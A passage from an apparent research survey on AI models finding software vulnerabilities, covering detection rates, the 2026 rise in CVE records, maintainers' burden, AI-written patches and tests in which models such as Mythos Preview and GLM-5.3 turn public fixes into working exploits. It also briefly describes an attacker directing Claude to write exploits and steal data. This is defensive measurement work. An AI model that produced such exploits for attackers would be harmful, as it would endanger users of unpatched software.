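An agent could achieve perfect precision by reporting only the flaw it was surest of. Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment gives a realistic version of this problem. They tested two open-weight models, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the lowest rate of false security reports of all 24 combinations, at 5.5%, and GLM-5.3, which had a rate of 15%. Only DeepSeek was therefore an expert by Lbath and colleagues' standard, and they cite its result as their evidence that open-weight models had reached expert precision.

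But DeepSeek found an average of 50 real security flaws per run, and GLM found 121. Someone who reviewed all of GLM's reports would reject about 21 false ones, compared with about 3 for DeepSeek, and would learn of 71 more real flaws. For a company checking its own code, the additional flaws are probably worth the extra review.

Across two runs of all 24 combinations, the models found 265 distinct security flaws in Conduit. The most productive one, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. The program probably contains flaws that no model found, in which case GLM-5.3's true recall is lower. The full study confirmed 65 further defects that none of these runs had reported, though some may not be security flaws.

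Chance also plays a large part. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran the same model twice, an average run found only 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were found by only one model. A developer whose agent finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the code is safe. The same agent might find a flaw on another run, and someone with a different model might find one that the developer's model can't.

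### Benchmarks with known flaws

SEC-bench Pro directly measures how often agents miss flaws by testing them on 344 that people have already found in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agent has to produce an input that triggers each flaw. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 13, or less than 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it completed.

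GPT-5.5's 58% could be higher or lower than the share of a browser's unknown flaws that it would find. It could be higher because the benchmark's flaws are public and the model may have seen them in training, or lower because an agent gets no credit for finding a flaw other than the one in the task. While building and running the benchmark, Lee and colleagues came across two previously unknown flaws in V8 and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of the V8 flaws.

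A low score can also be misleading, and GLM-5's 4% is weak evidence that such a model poses little danger. Its successor, GLM-5.1, found about 70 real security flaws per run in Conduit. The newer model is presumably better, but the main reason for the difference is probably that browser engines and the Linux kernel are among the hardest targets. A benchmark counts only particular flaws in particular programs, whereas someone searching real software can pick an easier program and look for any serious flaw in it. The models in this test also date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have overtaken them.

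### Does the model or the harness matter more?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most prominent example was a 27-year-old flaw the model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Niels Provos, a security engineer who had added the flawed code in 1998, thought the announcement gave the model too much credit. In a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, he argued that the ability to find such flaws comes from the harness, and described reproducing the discovery with models that anyone could use.

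The reproduction is weak evidence. Provos pointed the agent at code known to contain the flaw, which removed much of the difficulty of searching a whole operating system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but didn't prove it. Claude Opus 4.6 then proved it with some manual steering.

Provos's later results are more impressive. An improved version of the same harness found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. With GLM-5.1, it found a flaw that had been in a common library for 18 years. Provos is withholding the projects' names until they publish fixes, so outsiders can't yet check these claims. Provos also accepts that the model matters. A smaller model couldn't complete the procedure, and Provos used a stronger model than GLM-5.1 to help judge how serious the 18-year-old flaw was.

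Galea Curmi and Wilde tested the question more systematically by giving four models different amounts of help on Conduit. The minimal prompt simply asked the model to look for security vulnerabilities. The fuller prompt added guidance on types of flaw, severity and common false alarms. A third version also included a map of which functions call each other and how outside data reaches them. The table gives the number of confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs:

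| Model | Minimal prompt | Fuller prompt | Fuller prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a leading closed model | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5, a cheaper closed model | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave more weight to severe flaws, the improvement between the first and last columns was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. They conclude that a better harness helps weak models much more than strong ones.

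The middle column complicates this conclusion, because the fuller prompt worked better without the map for every model except Gemma. Most of the benefit therefore came from better instructions. GLM gained far more than Gemma. It found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and 83% as many with the fuller prompt, but its rate of false reports also rose from 13% to 28%.

These results suggest that a good harness can make up for a moderate difference between models but not a large one. Even at its best, Gemma found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt. The numbers are rough, since a model's result could change by a third from one run to the next. The models also ran in different agent software, so some of the differences between them may come from the harnesses. In a smaller test on 21 known flaws in other programs, each model found one or two more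 with the map, a difference too small to be conclusive.

Other evidence is mixed on whether the model or the harness matters more. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the security company Trail of Bits finished second of seven after choosing not to use the most advanced reasoning models and instead breaking the work into small, well-defined tasks for mid-range ones. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that the model matters more. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Better tools or a more thorough search may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it. Galea Curmi and Wilde didn't test Mythos, so their study can't be used to judge how much of its success depends on the harness.

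It may not be possible to separate the model's effect from the harness's completely. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 found 49.5 security flaws per run in Conduit, while the older Opus 4.6 found 65, possibly because the prompt suited the older model better. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that XBOW had to change its prompts to get the full benefit of Opus 4.7. Researchers who use one harness for every model may therefore underrate a new model, but if they adapt the harness to each model, they are no longer comparing the models alone.

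## The rise in reported flaws and the capacity to fix them

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded flaws (CVE records) published from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. People had to check each of these flaws and should have fixed it, and for much open-source software those people are volunteers.

### What changed in the public record

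| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated Critical or High | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (to October) |

Nearly all of the growth happened during 2026. Issuers published 4,302 records in January, slightly above the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month, and 16,949 in October. The number of records rose for every type of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest issuers, but six of these issuers accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

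Google's figures look more modest, mainly because they cover a different period. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Google's count stopped in August, before the highest month in Lbath and colleagues' data, and it compared months within one year.

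The two counts must also differ in method, because Google's January figure is 743 higher. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) describes Google's numbers as CVE disclosures, so flaws without a CVE identifier probably don't explain the gap. Google may date a flaw by when it was first announced, while Lbath and colleagues may use the date its record was published. Some flaws would then fall in different months in the two counts.

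The number of reported flaws has risen faster than forecast. Greig reports that CISA counted more than 67,000 new records by late September and that experts expected 96,000 for the whole year. If issuers kept publishing at October's rate, the year's total would be about 124,000.

Issuers also gave a larger share of flaws a CVSS score of 7 or higher, which counts as High or Critical. The increase remains when Lbath and colleagues compare only the same issuers or the same types of flaw. Part of the increase continues an older trend. Among a fixed set of issuers, the share rose by four percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, then by eleven in 2026.

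It isn't clear whether the flaws AI finds are more severe than those people find. Records that name an AI finder were about as likely to be rated Critical or High as the same issuers' other records. Markovic reports that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, but people may be more likely to announce these flaws than minor ones. Severity scores are also judgements, and language models tend to overstate them, so an issuer that accepts the score in an AI-written report may publish a higher score for the same kind of flaw.

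Some of the newly reported flaws had survived for at least ten years. Among flaws of known age, issuers published 6 to 11 times as many severe ones this old each month between July and October 2026 as they had in 2025. Most of that increase follows the rise in all records, but the share of old flaws among the dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most of the Linux kernel's flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the result may not hold for software in general.

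Some practitioners expect the surge to end once agents have searched the existing code. That would happen only if flaws are sparse enough for each fix to noticeably reduce the number left. Research from before language models is divided. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that reports about OpenBSD declined after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out in the code they could date.

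First-time finders received 70% of the credits for finding flaws in 2026, after their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find flaws. This is plausible, but only 43% of the 2026 records credit anyone, and a veteran using a new pseudonym would count as a first-time finder.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

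In each quarter of 2026, between 2.4% and 2.8% of CVE records credited an AI system as the finder. Counting only these records, AI systems would account for about 2,000 of the 50,000 extra records. The true number is probably much higher, because credits usually name a person or company and omit the tool. A researcher who used an agent to find the missing length check in the picture library would normally be credited under their own name.

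The timing suggests that AI did much more. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Software makers with access to the newest models also reported far more flaws in their own products. According to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did in 2025* (2026), Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. One Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google attributes the speed of discovery to better AI models.

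The same pattern appears across the whole CVE list. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing no more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors could always read their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

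There are other possible explanations for at least part of the rise:

- **Issuers may have changed their habits.** A vendor that starts assigning identifiers to flaws it used to fix silently will raise the count without finding anything new. With six issuers behind two-thirds of the increase, a few such decisions could matter a lot.
- **The count was already growing.** Greig cites figures from CISA in which annual submissions to the NVD grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025.
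- **There is more software to search.** Developers now produce code faster with AI, and new code brings new flaws. This can't be the whole explanation, because so many of the flaws are more than ten years old.
- **More people are looking.** The publicity around Mythos Preview may have drawn newcomers to the field, though most of them presumably use AI too.

AI is probably the largest cause of the increase in reported flaws. The main evidence is that the count rose so steeply just as capable agents became available. Nobody can yet say whether AI accounts for half of the increase or nearly all of it. Issuers could make its share much easier to estimate by recording which tool found each flaw, as Lbath and colleagues recommend.

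### From false reports to too many good ones

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has described the change from the maintainers' side for almost two years. In May 2025 he was furious, saying that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help and would immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The term refers to reports that look plausible but describe flaws that don't exist. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of curl's reports in 2025 were confirmed.

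In *A curl 2025 review*, Stenberg complained that the number of slop reports had exploded, but also credited AI-powered analysers, mainly from the companies ZeroPath and AISLE, with several hundred bug fixes. One likely reason for the difference is that these companies check their reports more carefully, since a false report would embarrass a company promoting its analyser more than it would an anonymous stranger hoping for a reward. In mid-December, curl was preparing to announce three vulnerabilities, all found with AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

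At the end of January 2026, the curl project announced that it would stop paying for reports, and the bounty closed on 1 February (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake, and from 1 March the project took reports on HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

Ending the payments didn't stop the reports. In March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. A month later, reports were arriving at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. They had also become much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's post, puts the share of reports that were confirmed at 15% to 16%.

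Ending payments may have helped by driving away people who sent worthless reports, but better models arrived in the same months. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, described the same trend in a poll that Stenberg ran on social media. The poll is weak evidence, but it suggests a broader cause than curl's own policy.

In October 2026, people who object to AI were still advising Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replied in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that almost all of it had disappeared since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and they were usually accurate but far too long. Stenberg described the new problem as "high volume, high quality" and called it much harder than the old one.

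Valid reports create more work than false ones. Once maintainers recognize that a report is false, they can close it. For a valid one, they have to write and test a fix, look for related mistakes, work out which versions are affected, and publish an advisory. Suppose a project received 100 reports in 2025, and 5 described real vulnerabilities. If the volume doubled and the confirmed share rose to 15%, it would have 30 vulnerabilities to fix, six times as many. Curl's increase was larger. The project published nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and had confirmed 81 in 2026 when Stenberg counted them in November.

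The team has tried several ways of coping. Since 26 October it has handled minor flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help to assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. In July it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, so that the maintainers could have a holiday. It has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, but it can't dismiss every minor one, because the CVE Program lets reporters appeal. In one appeal, the program asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing that the flaw didn't need an identifier.

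### One batch of 45 findings

In November curl received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

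The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. As Stenberg says, part of the gap comes from the team's stricter standard. Even so, a claim that a system's findings are "90% correct" could mean either that somebody confirmed the bugs were real or that somebody confirmed they were dangerous. Lbath and colleagues note that confirmed shares range from curl's 5% in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library, and differences in definition may explain some of that range.

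Stenberg was not impressed by this batch, and suggested that curl might reconsider its participation if the findings stayed so trivial. But the same scanner had also led to the discovery of one of the worst curl flaws in years. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September, the team confirmed it within hours, and the maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A maintainer who stops reading after many trivial reports could easily miss a serious one.

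### How bounty programmes responded

Commercial programmes are also receiving many more reports. The number submitted through HackerOne grew by 76% in the year to March 2026, and only about a quarter were valid. At those rates, a programme that used to receive 100 reports a month would now receive 176 and have to reject about 132 of them.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, cut its payouts and paused. Lbath and colleagues list it among the organisations reporting that flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed. If so, the pause makes sense, since each payment for a new flaw adds to the maintainers' queue. Lbath and colleagues recommend that bounty programmes and other funders pay for review, patches and adapting fixes to older versions before they pay for more findings.

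GitHub's programme and Google's programme for open-source software took a different approach and now require proof with each report. This should help against unchecked reports pasted from a chatbot, but it will do less about the current problem, because agents are now good at producing proofs. Stenberg observes that writing a proof used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the new rules' effect.

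### Which reports lead to a fix

Some programmes get nearly all of their reports fixed, while others get very few fixed. The table gives the figures that Lbath and colleagues collected for eight programmes. OSS-Fuzz automatically fuzzes open-source projects, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. Big Sleep is an AI system from Google, and the security company Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet.

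| Programme | How reports reach the code's owner | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
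| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers may well fix reports that arrive in small, carefully chosen numbers and be overwhelmed by the rest, but the table doesn't prove this. Project Zero's reports had up to three years to be fixed before anyone counted, whereas many of Anthropic's were only months old in November. If maintainers eventually fix half of Anthropic's reports, the 5% figure will have been low mainly because the reports were recent.

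The flaws differ too. People who pick 87 findings from a much larger number tend to choose serious ones with clear proofs, which any maintainer would fix first. A bulk programme also sends minor and doubtful ones, some of which the maintainer is right to leave alone. Even the two Anthropic rows aren't a fair test of outside review. The firms that checked the Mythos Preview findings were given those the model had rated high or critical, so the reports that skipped review probably include more trivial flaws. To measure the effect of review, someone would have to randomly assign comparable flaws to go either through a reviewer or straight to the maintainer.

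The table shows that the problem is older than language models. Before AI agents reported flaws in bulk, Linux developers were already leaving about three-quarters of syzbot's reports unfixed after 90 days. AI agents now produce such reports for other projects too.

Curl's batch of 45 findings suggests that willingness and staffing matter at least as much as the number of reports. Most of the findings were trivial, but the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by the time Stenberg wrote about them later the same month. Curl had asked for the scan and has several experienced maintainers. A project with one tired volunteer who had not asked for a scan could leave the same findings untouched for a year.

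Large vendors such as Oracle and Google can fix flaws most easily. When their own staff find one, they can decide how serious it is, write the fix and ship it without having to persuade anyone outside the company. Three vendors shipped many times more fixes after they started scanning their own code. This helps their users, but we can't tell from the number of fixes how many flaws remain.

### Why the usual time to fix has barely changed

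The Zero Day Initiative's yearly median time to fix a flaw has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016. It should be rising if maintainers are overwhelmed.

This median covers only flaws that maintainers fixed. If maintainers receive 100 reports in one year and fix 80 of them, half in less than 100 days, the median is 100 days. If they receive 400 reports the next year and again fix 80 at the same speed, the median is still 100 days, although the share fixed has fallen from 80% to 20%.

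The Zero Day Initiative also deals with a different set of flaws from the bulk programmes. It chooses which findings to buy, and most of the vendors that receive them have paid security staff and a deadline to meet. Vendors therefore have good reason to handle these reports first, however long the queue gets. None of the 1,417 advisories in Lbath and colleagues' sample credits an AI system. The steady median is decent evidence that established coordinated disclosure still works, but it is almost no guide to how disclosure works for volunteers who receive AI findings in bulk.

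In the most recent quarter, the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the 120-day deadline. This may be a warning sign, but the figure rests on 28 fixed cases from six weeks, so it could easily be chance. A slowdown would also take months to show up in these figures, because a vendor struggling with a report it received in August won't appear in the data until it releases the fix.

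Chrome's figures, by contrast, suggest that a well-funded team can handle AI reports without slowing down. Its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be easier to act on because they include a working proof, or they may describe more urgent flaws.

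### Patches written by AI

If the work of repair is what slows progress, agents could write the fixes too, but a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. Even in the picture library, where the fix is a single comparison, an agent might reject only files whose length number is exactly 65,535. The researcher's proof would no longer crash the library and ordinary pictures would still open, but an attacker could use a file with 65,534 instead.

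Lbath and colleagues therefore count a patch as correct only if it removes the cause without breaking the software, and if the maintainer or an independent check confirms this. By that standard, the evidence on patching is much thinner than the evidence on discovery:

| System | Published result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CodeMender | Open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes by October 2025 | How many fixes the projects turned down |
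| PortGPT, which adapts existing fixes to older versions of Linux | Maintainers accepted every fix submitted | Whether it could write an original fix as well |
| Patch the Planet | Maintainers accepted 69% of its patches | How many of those fully remove the flaw |
| OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners | Developers later withdrew 0.53% of its fixes | How many of the rest are incomplete |

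The 0.53% is the most impressive number here, since it means about one fix in 190 had to be withdrawn. Lbath and colleagues cite it in judging the Defense Factory's patches as good as an expert's. But developers usually withdraw a fix because it breaks something that users notice. If a patch only partly fixes the flaw, nobody may notice until an attacker does. So the withdrawal rate can't be compared with the 7% of older fixes that failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The 0.53% is also OpenAI's figure for its own product.

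Maintainers have fixed only 24% of the flaws reported by the Patch the Planet programme, but they accepted 69% of its patches. This may be because maintainers with no time to write a fix still have time to review one. It could also be because the programme wrote patches mainly for the simpler flaws, or for projects that had already replied.

Curl's maintainers found the proposed fixes less useful. Several of the 45 findings included one. Stenberg says that a few were almost exactly what the team needed, but that more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix by hand. The one finding that was completely wrong suggested changing code that was already correct. If a maintainer had accepted that change without reading it closely, it would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

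Agents can also check patches, but few people have measured how well they do it. On a benchmark of real fixes, a language model that judged patches agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases, which is accurate enough to help sort patches but not to merge them without a person's approval. Another benchmark study found that a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities through its repairs. Most of the evidence from real software comes from the companies that sell the systems.

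Lbath and colleagues call remediation the least measured part of their survey, and found few reports that count how many AI-written patches prove correct. An independent team could start with CodeMender's first 72 fixes, which are public and more than a year old, and check them for incomplete repairs, as researchers have done for older fixes.

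## From a published fix to mass exploitation

Even a perfect fix helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was while many users are still running the old version. The worst outcome is mass exploitation, in which attackers use one vulnerability against many unrelated organisations within a short time. In tests published since June 2026, AI agents turned fixes into working exploits within hours. Public records of real attacks have changed much less, which could have several explanations.

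### What mass exploitation needs

Over a US holiday weekend in late May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p began attacking MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send large files. Progress Software, the program's maker, released a fix a few days later, on 31 May. Cl0p copied organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The attacks eventually affected more than 2,500 organisations, many of which had never used MOVEit but had given data to a company that did, such as a payroll provider.

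The campaign met five conditions, and AI affects some of them much more than others:

| Condition | In the MOVEit attacks | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations use the software | Thousands of companies and agencies relied on MOVEit | Almost nothing |
| Attackers can reach it remotely | The servers were on the internet so that outsiders could exchange files | Little, though AI finds many flaws of this kind |
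| The exploit works reliably | Cl0p could use one flaw against servers around the world | A great deal, by cutting the time and skill needed to write an exploit |
| Fixes come late or spread slowly | No fix existed for the first few days | Little so far, because people still have to install fixes |
| The attackers can profit | Victims feared the publication of their data | The attackers' costs, but not what victims will pay |

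The third condition used to limit attackers most. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes exploit writing as the step that depended most on scarce experts. Even with a working exploit, attackers still have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Agents can also help with some of the other steps. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and left it to research exposed services, write exploit code and collect the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Lawfare argues that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same work.

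Cl0p carried out mass exploitation without AI. But if AI removed the need for an expert to write the exploit, many more groups could run such campaigns, and run them more often.

### Why a fix gives the flaw away

The fix for the invented picture library added a length check that showed where the flaw was. After that, an attacker only had to write the exploit, whereas before 10 April they would have had to search the whole parser without knowing whether it contained a flaw.

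For most software, this last step used to take weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, for which a public exploit took about two weeks in 2023. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Companies that waited for a monthly maintenance day to install fixes were therefore usually safe.

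The patch gap consists of the time between the public commit and the release, and the time users then take to install the new version. In the picture library's case, the first part lasted four days, during which users had nothing to install. Makers of closed software avoid most of this first part because nobody outside the company sees the fix until it ships. Attackers can still compare the old and new compiled programs, although this is harder than comparing source code.

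Sometimes a vague description of a flaw is enough for someone to develop an exploit. A 2024 security audit found one of the two PHP2Shell flaws, which affected PHP, the language behind much of the web. The PHP Foundation set the finding aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's review of that month's incidents. Two security teams using AI found a way in 2026.

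It is unclear whether n-days or zero-days will do more harm as exploits get cheaper. A zero-day leaves every user exposed, as in the MOVEit attacks, while an n-day threatens only those who haven't updated. But an attacker looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program and may find nothing, whereas vendors publish thousands of fixes a month that each point to a real flaw. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute the growth in exploitation in 2026 to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

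Google's zero-day counts also show no clear trend before 2026. Google tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It defines a zero-day here as a flaw that attackers exploited before a public patch existed.

Ninety zero-days is still a large number next to the 127 exploited flaws of all kinds that Google counted for 2025. If the two counts cover roughly the same attacks, most of the newly disclosed flaws that attackers used that year were zero-days. But the comparison understates the importance of n-days. A flaw disclosed in 2022 and first exploited in 2025 would not be among the 127. The counts also ignore the number of victims, so a zero-day used against five embassies counts the same as an n-day used against five thousand companies.

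### Turning fixes into exploits in tests

Xiao and colleagues tested whether models could exploit flaws for which a fix was already public. They ran one test on 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, with source code, and another on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without source code. The models had to trigger each flaw and then turn it into a working exploit. Automated checks confirmed the results, and a Firefox exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one.

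| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its eighth in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The Windows flaws were more recent than the models' training data, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That overstates their results, since Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each test.

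The tests also left out parts of a real attack. The models were given the security fix, while an attacker watching a busy project has to pick it out from hundreds of other changes. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so the exploits didn't have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the machine, so they would be useful after a break-in but don't provide the remote access that mass exploitation needs.

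Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Triggering a flaw falls short of exploiting it, but the model also built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Operators can use such ratings to decide which patches to install first, but ratings based on what human experts find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model finds difficult.

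Most attackers presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. Four months later, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the experiment. Epoch AI gave the model only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

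It succeeded against all six versions for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work. This test was more realistic than Anthropic's in one important respect, because the exploits had to work against the whole browser. The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and building a realistic test environment.

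The six successes were also not fully independent, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a published fix with the same undisclosed flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make later attacks harder. GLM-5.3 might have failed against some of the six versions if Mozilla had repaired the flaw in September.

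The same approach failed against Chrome, again after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that a better open-weight model might succeed, but the result shows that, for now, a well-defended program can resist a model that succeeds against a similar program every time.

OpenAI has since reported the largest results of this kind. Its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and produced 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Like the Windows exploits, these raise the privileges of someone who already has access. But they suggest that the earlier successes weren't limited to a few convenient flaws.

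### Why the records of real attacks seem to disagree

Several organisations track which flaws attackers exploit and how quickly. Greig reports Google's counts. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports figures from VulnCheck, which keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities separate from CISA's. Mandiant has published the average time to exploit for several years.

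| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's count | Flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period | 127 in 2025; 141 in January–August 2026 |
| VulnCheck's exploited share | Flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery | 1.3% exploited (14 of 1,061) |
| VulnCheck's median delay | From CVE record to VulnCheck's list, for all flaws added | 120 days in 2025; 80 in the first half of 2026 |
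| Lbath and colleagues' median delay | From CVE record to CISA's list, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant's average time to exploit | From fix to first known attack | 63 days in 2018–2019; 5 days in 2023 |

Google counted about 11 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, an increase of two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, possibly because it compares 2026 with the same months of 2025. By either figure, exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure, which more than doubled, so the typical new flaw was no more likely to be attacked than before.

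VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list in six months. Its total is much higher than Google's, partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. A third of the entries concern content management systems, the software that runs many websites.

The two median delays can differ without conflicting because they cover different groups of flaws. Suppose a list of exploited flaws gains six entries in one year, added 1, 2, 4, 150, 400 and 900 days after their records appeared. The median delay is 77 days. If the next year is identical except that nobody exploits the 900-day-old flaw, the median falls to 4 days, although no attacker got faster. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the median is 2 days in both years. VulnCheck's drop from 120 days to 80 could therefore come largely from a change in how many old flaws attackers began to exploit. The surge in new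 records would also make the average exploited flaw younger.

VulnCheck's other figures support this explanation. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of the CVE record stayed at roughly 200 per half-year, and the share exploited on or before the day of the record fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. This agrees with Lbath and colleagues, who found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack.

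However, CISA's list would be a poor way to detect the change that Xiao and colleagues describe, because the evidence CISA requires takes time to gather. If the time attackers need to write an exploit fell from three days to three hours, the median delay to listing might barely change.

Most of the sharp fall in Mandiant's average happened before language models could write exploits, so AI can't have started the trend, though it may continue it. Google gives another reason for faster attacks, which is that Chinese espionage groups have become better at developing exploits quickly and distributing them among otherwise separate groups.

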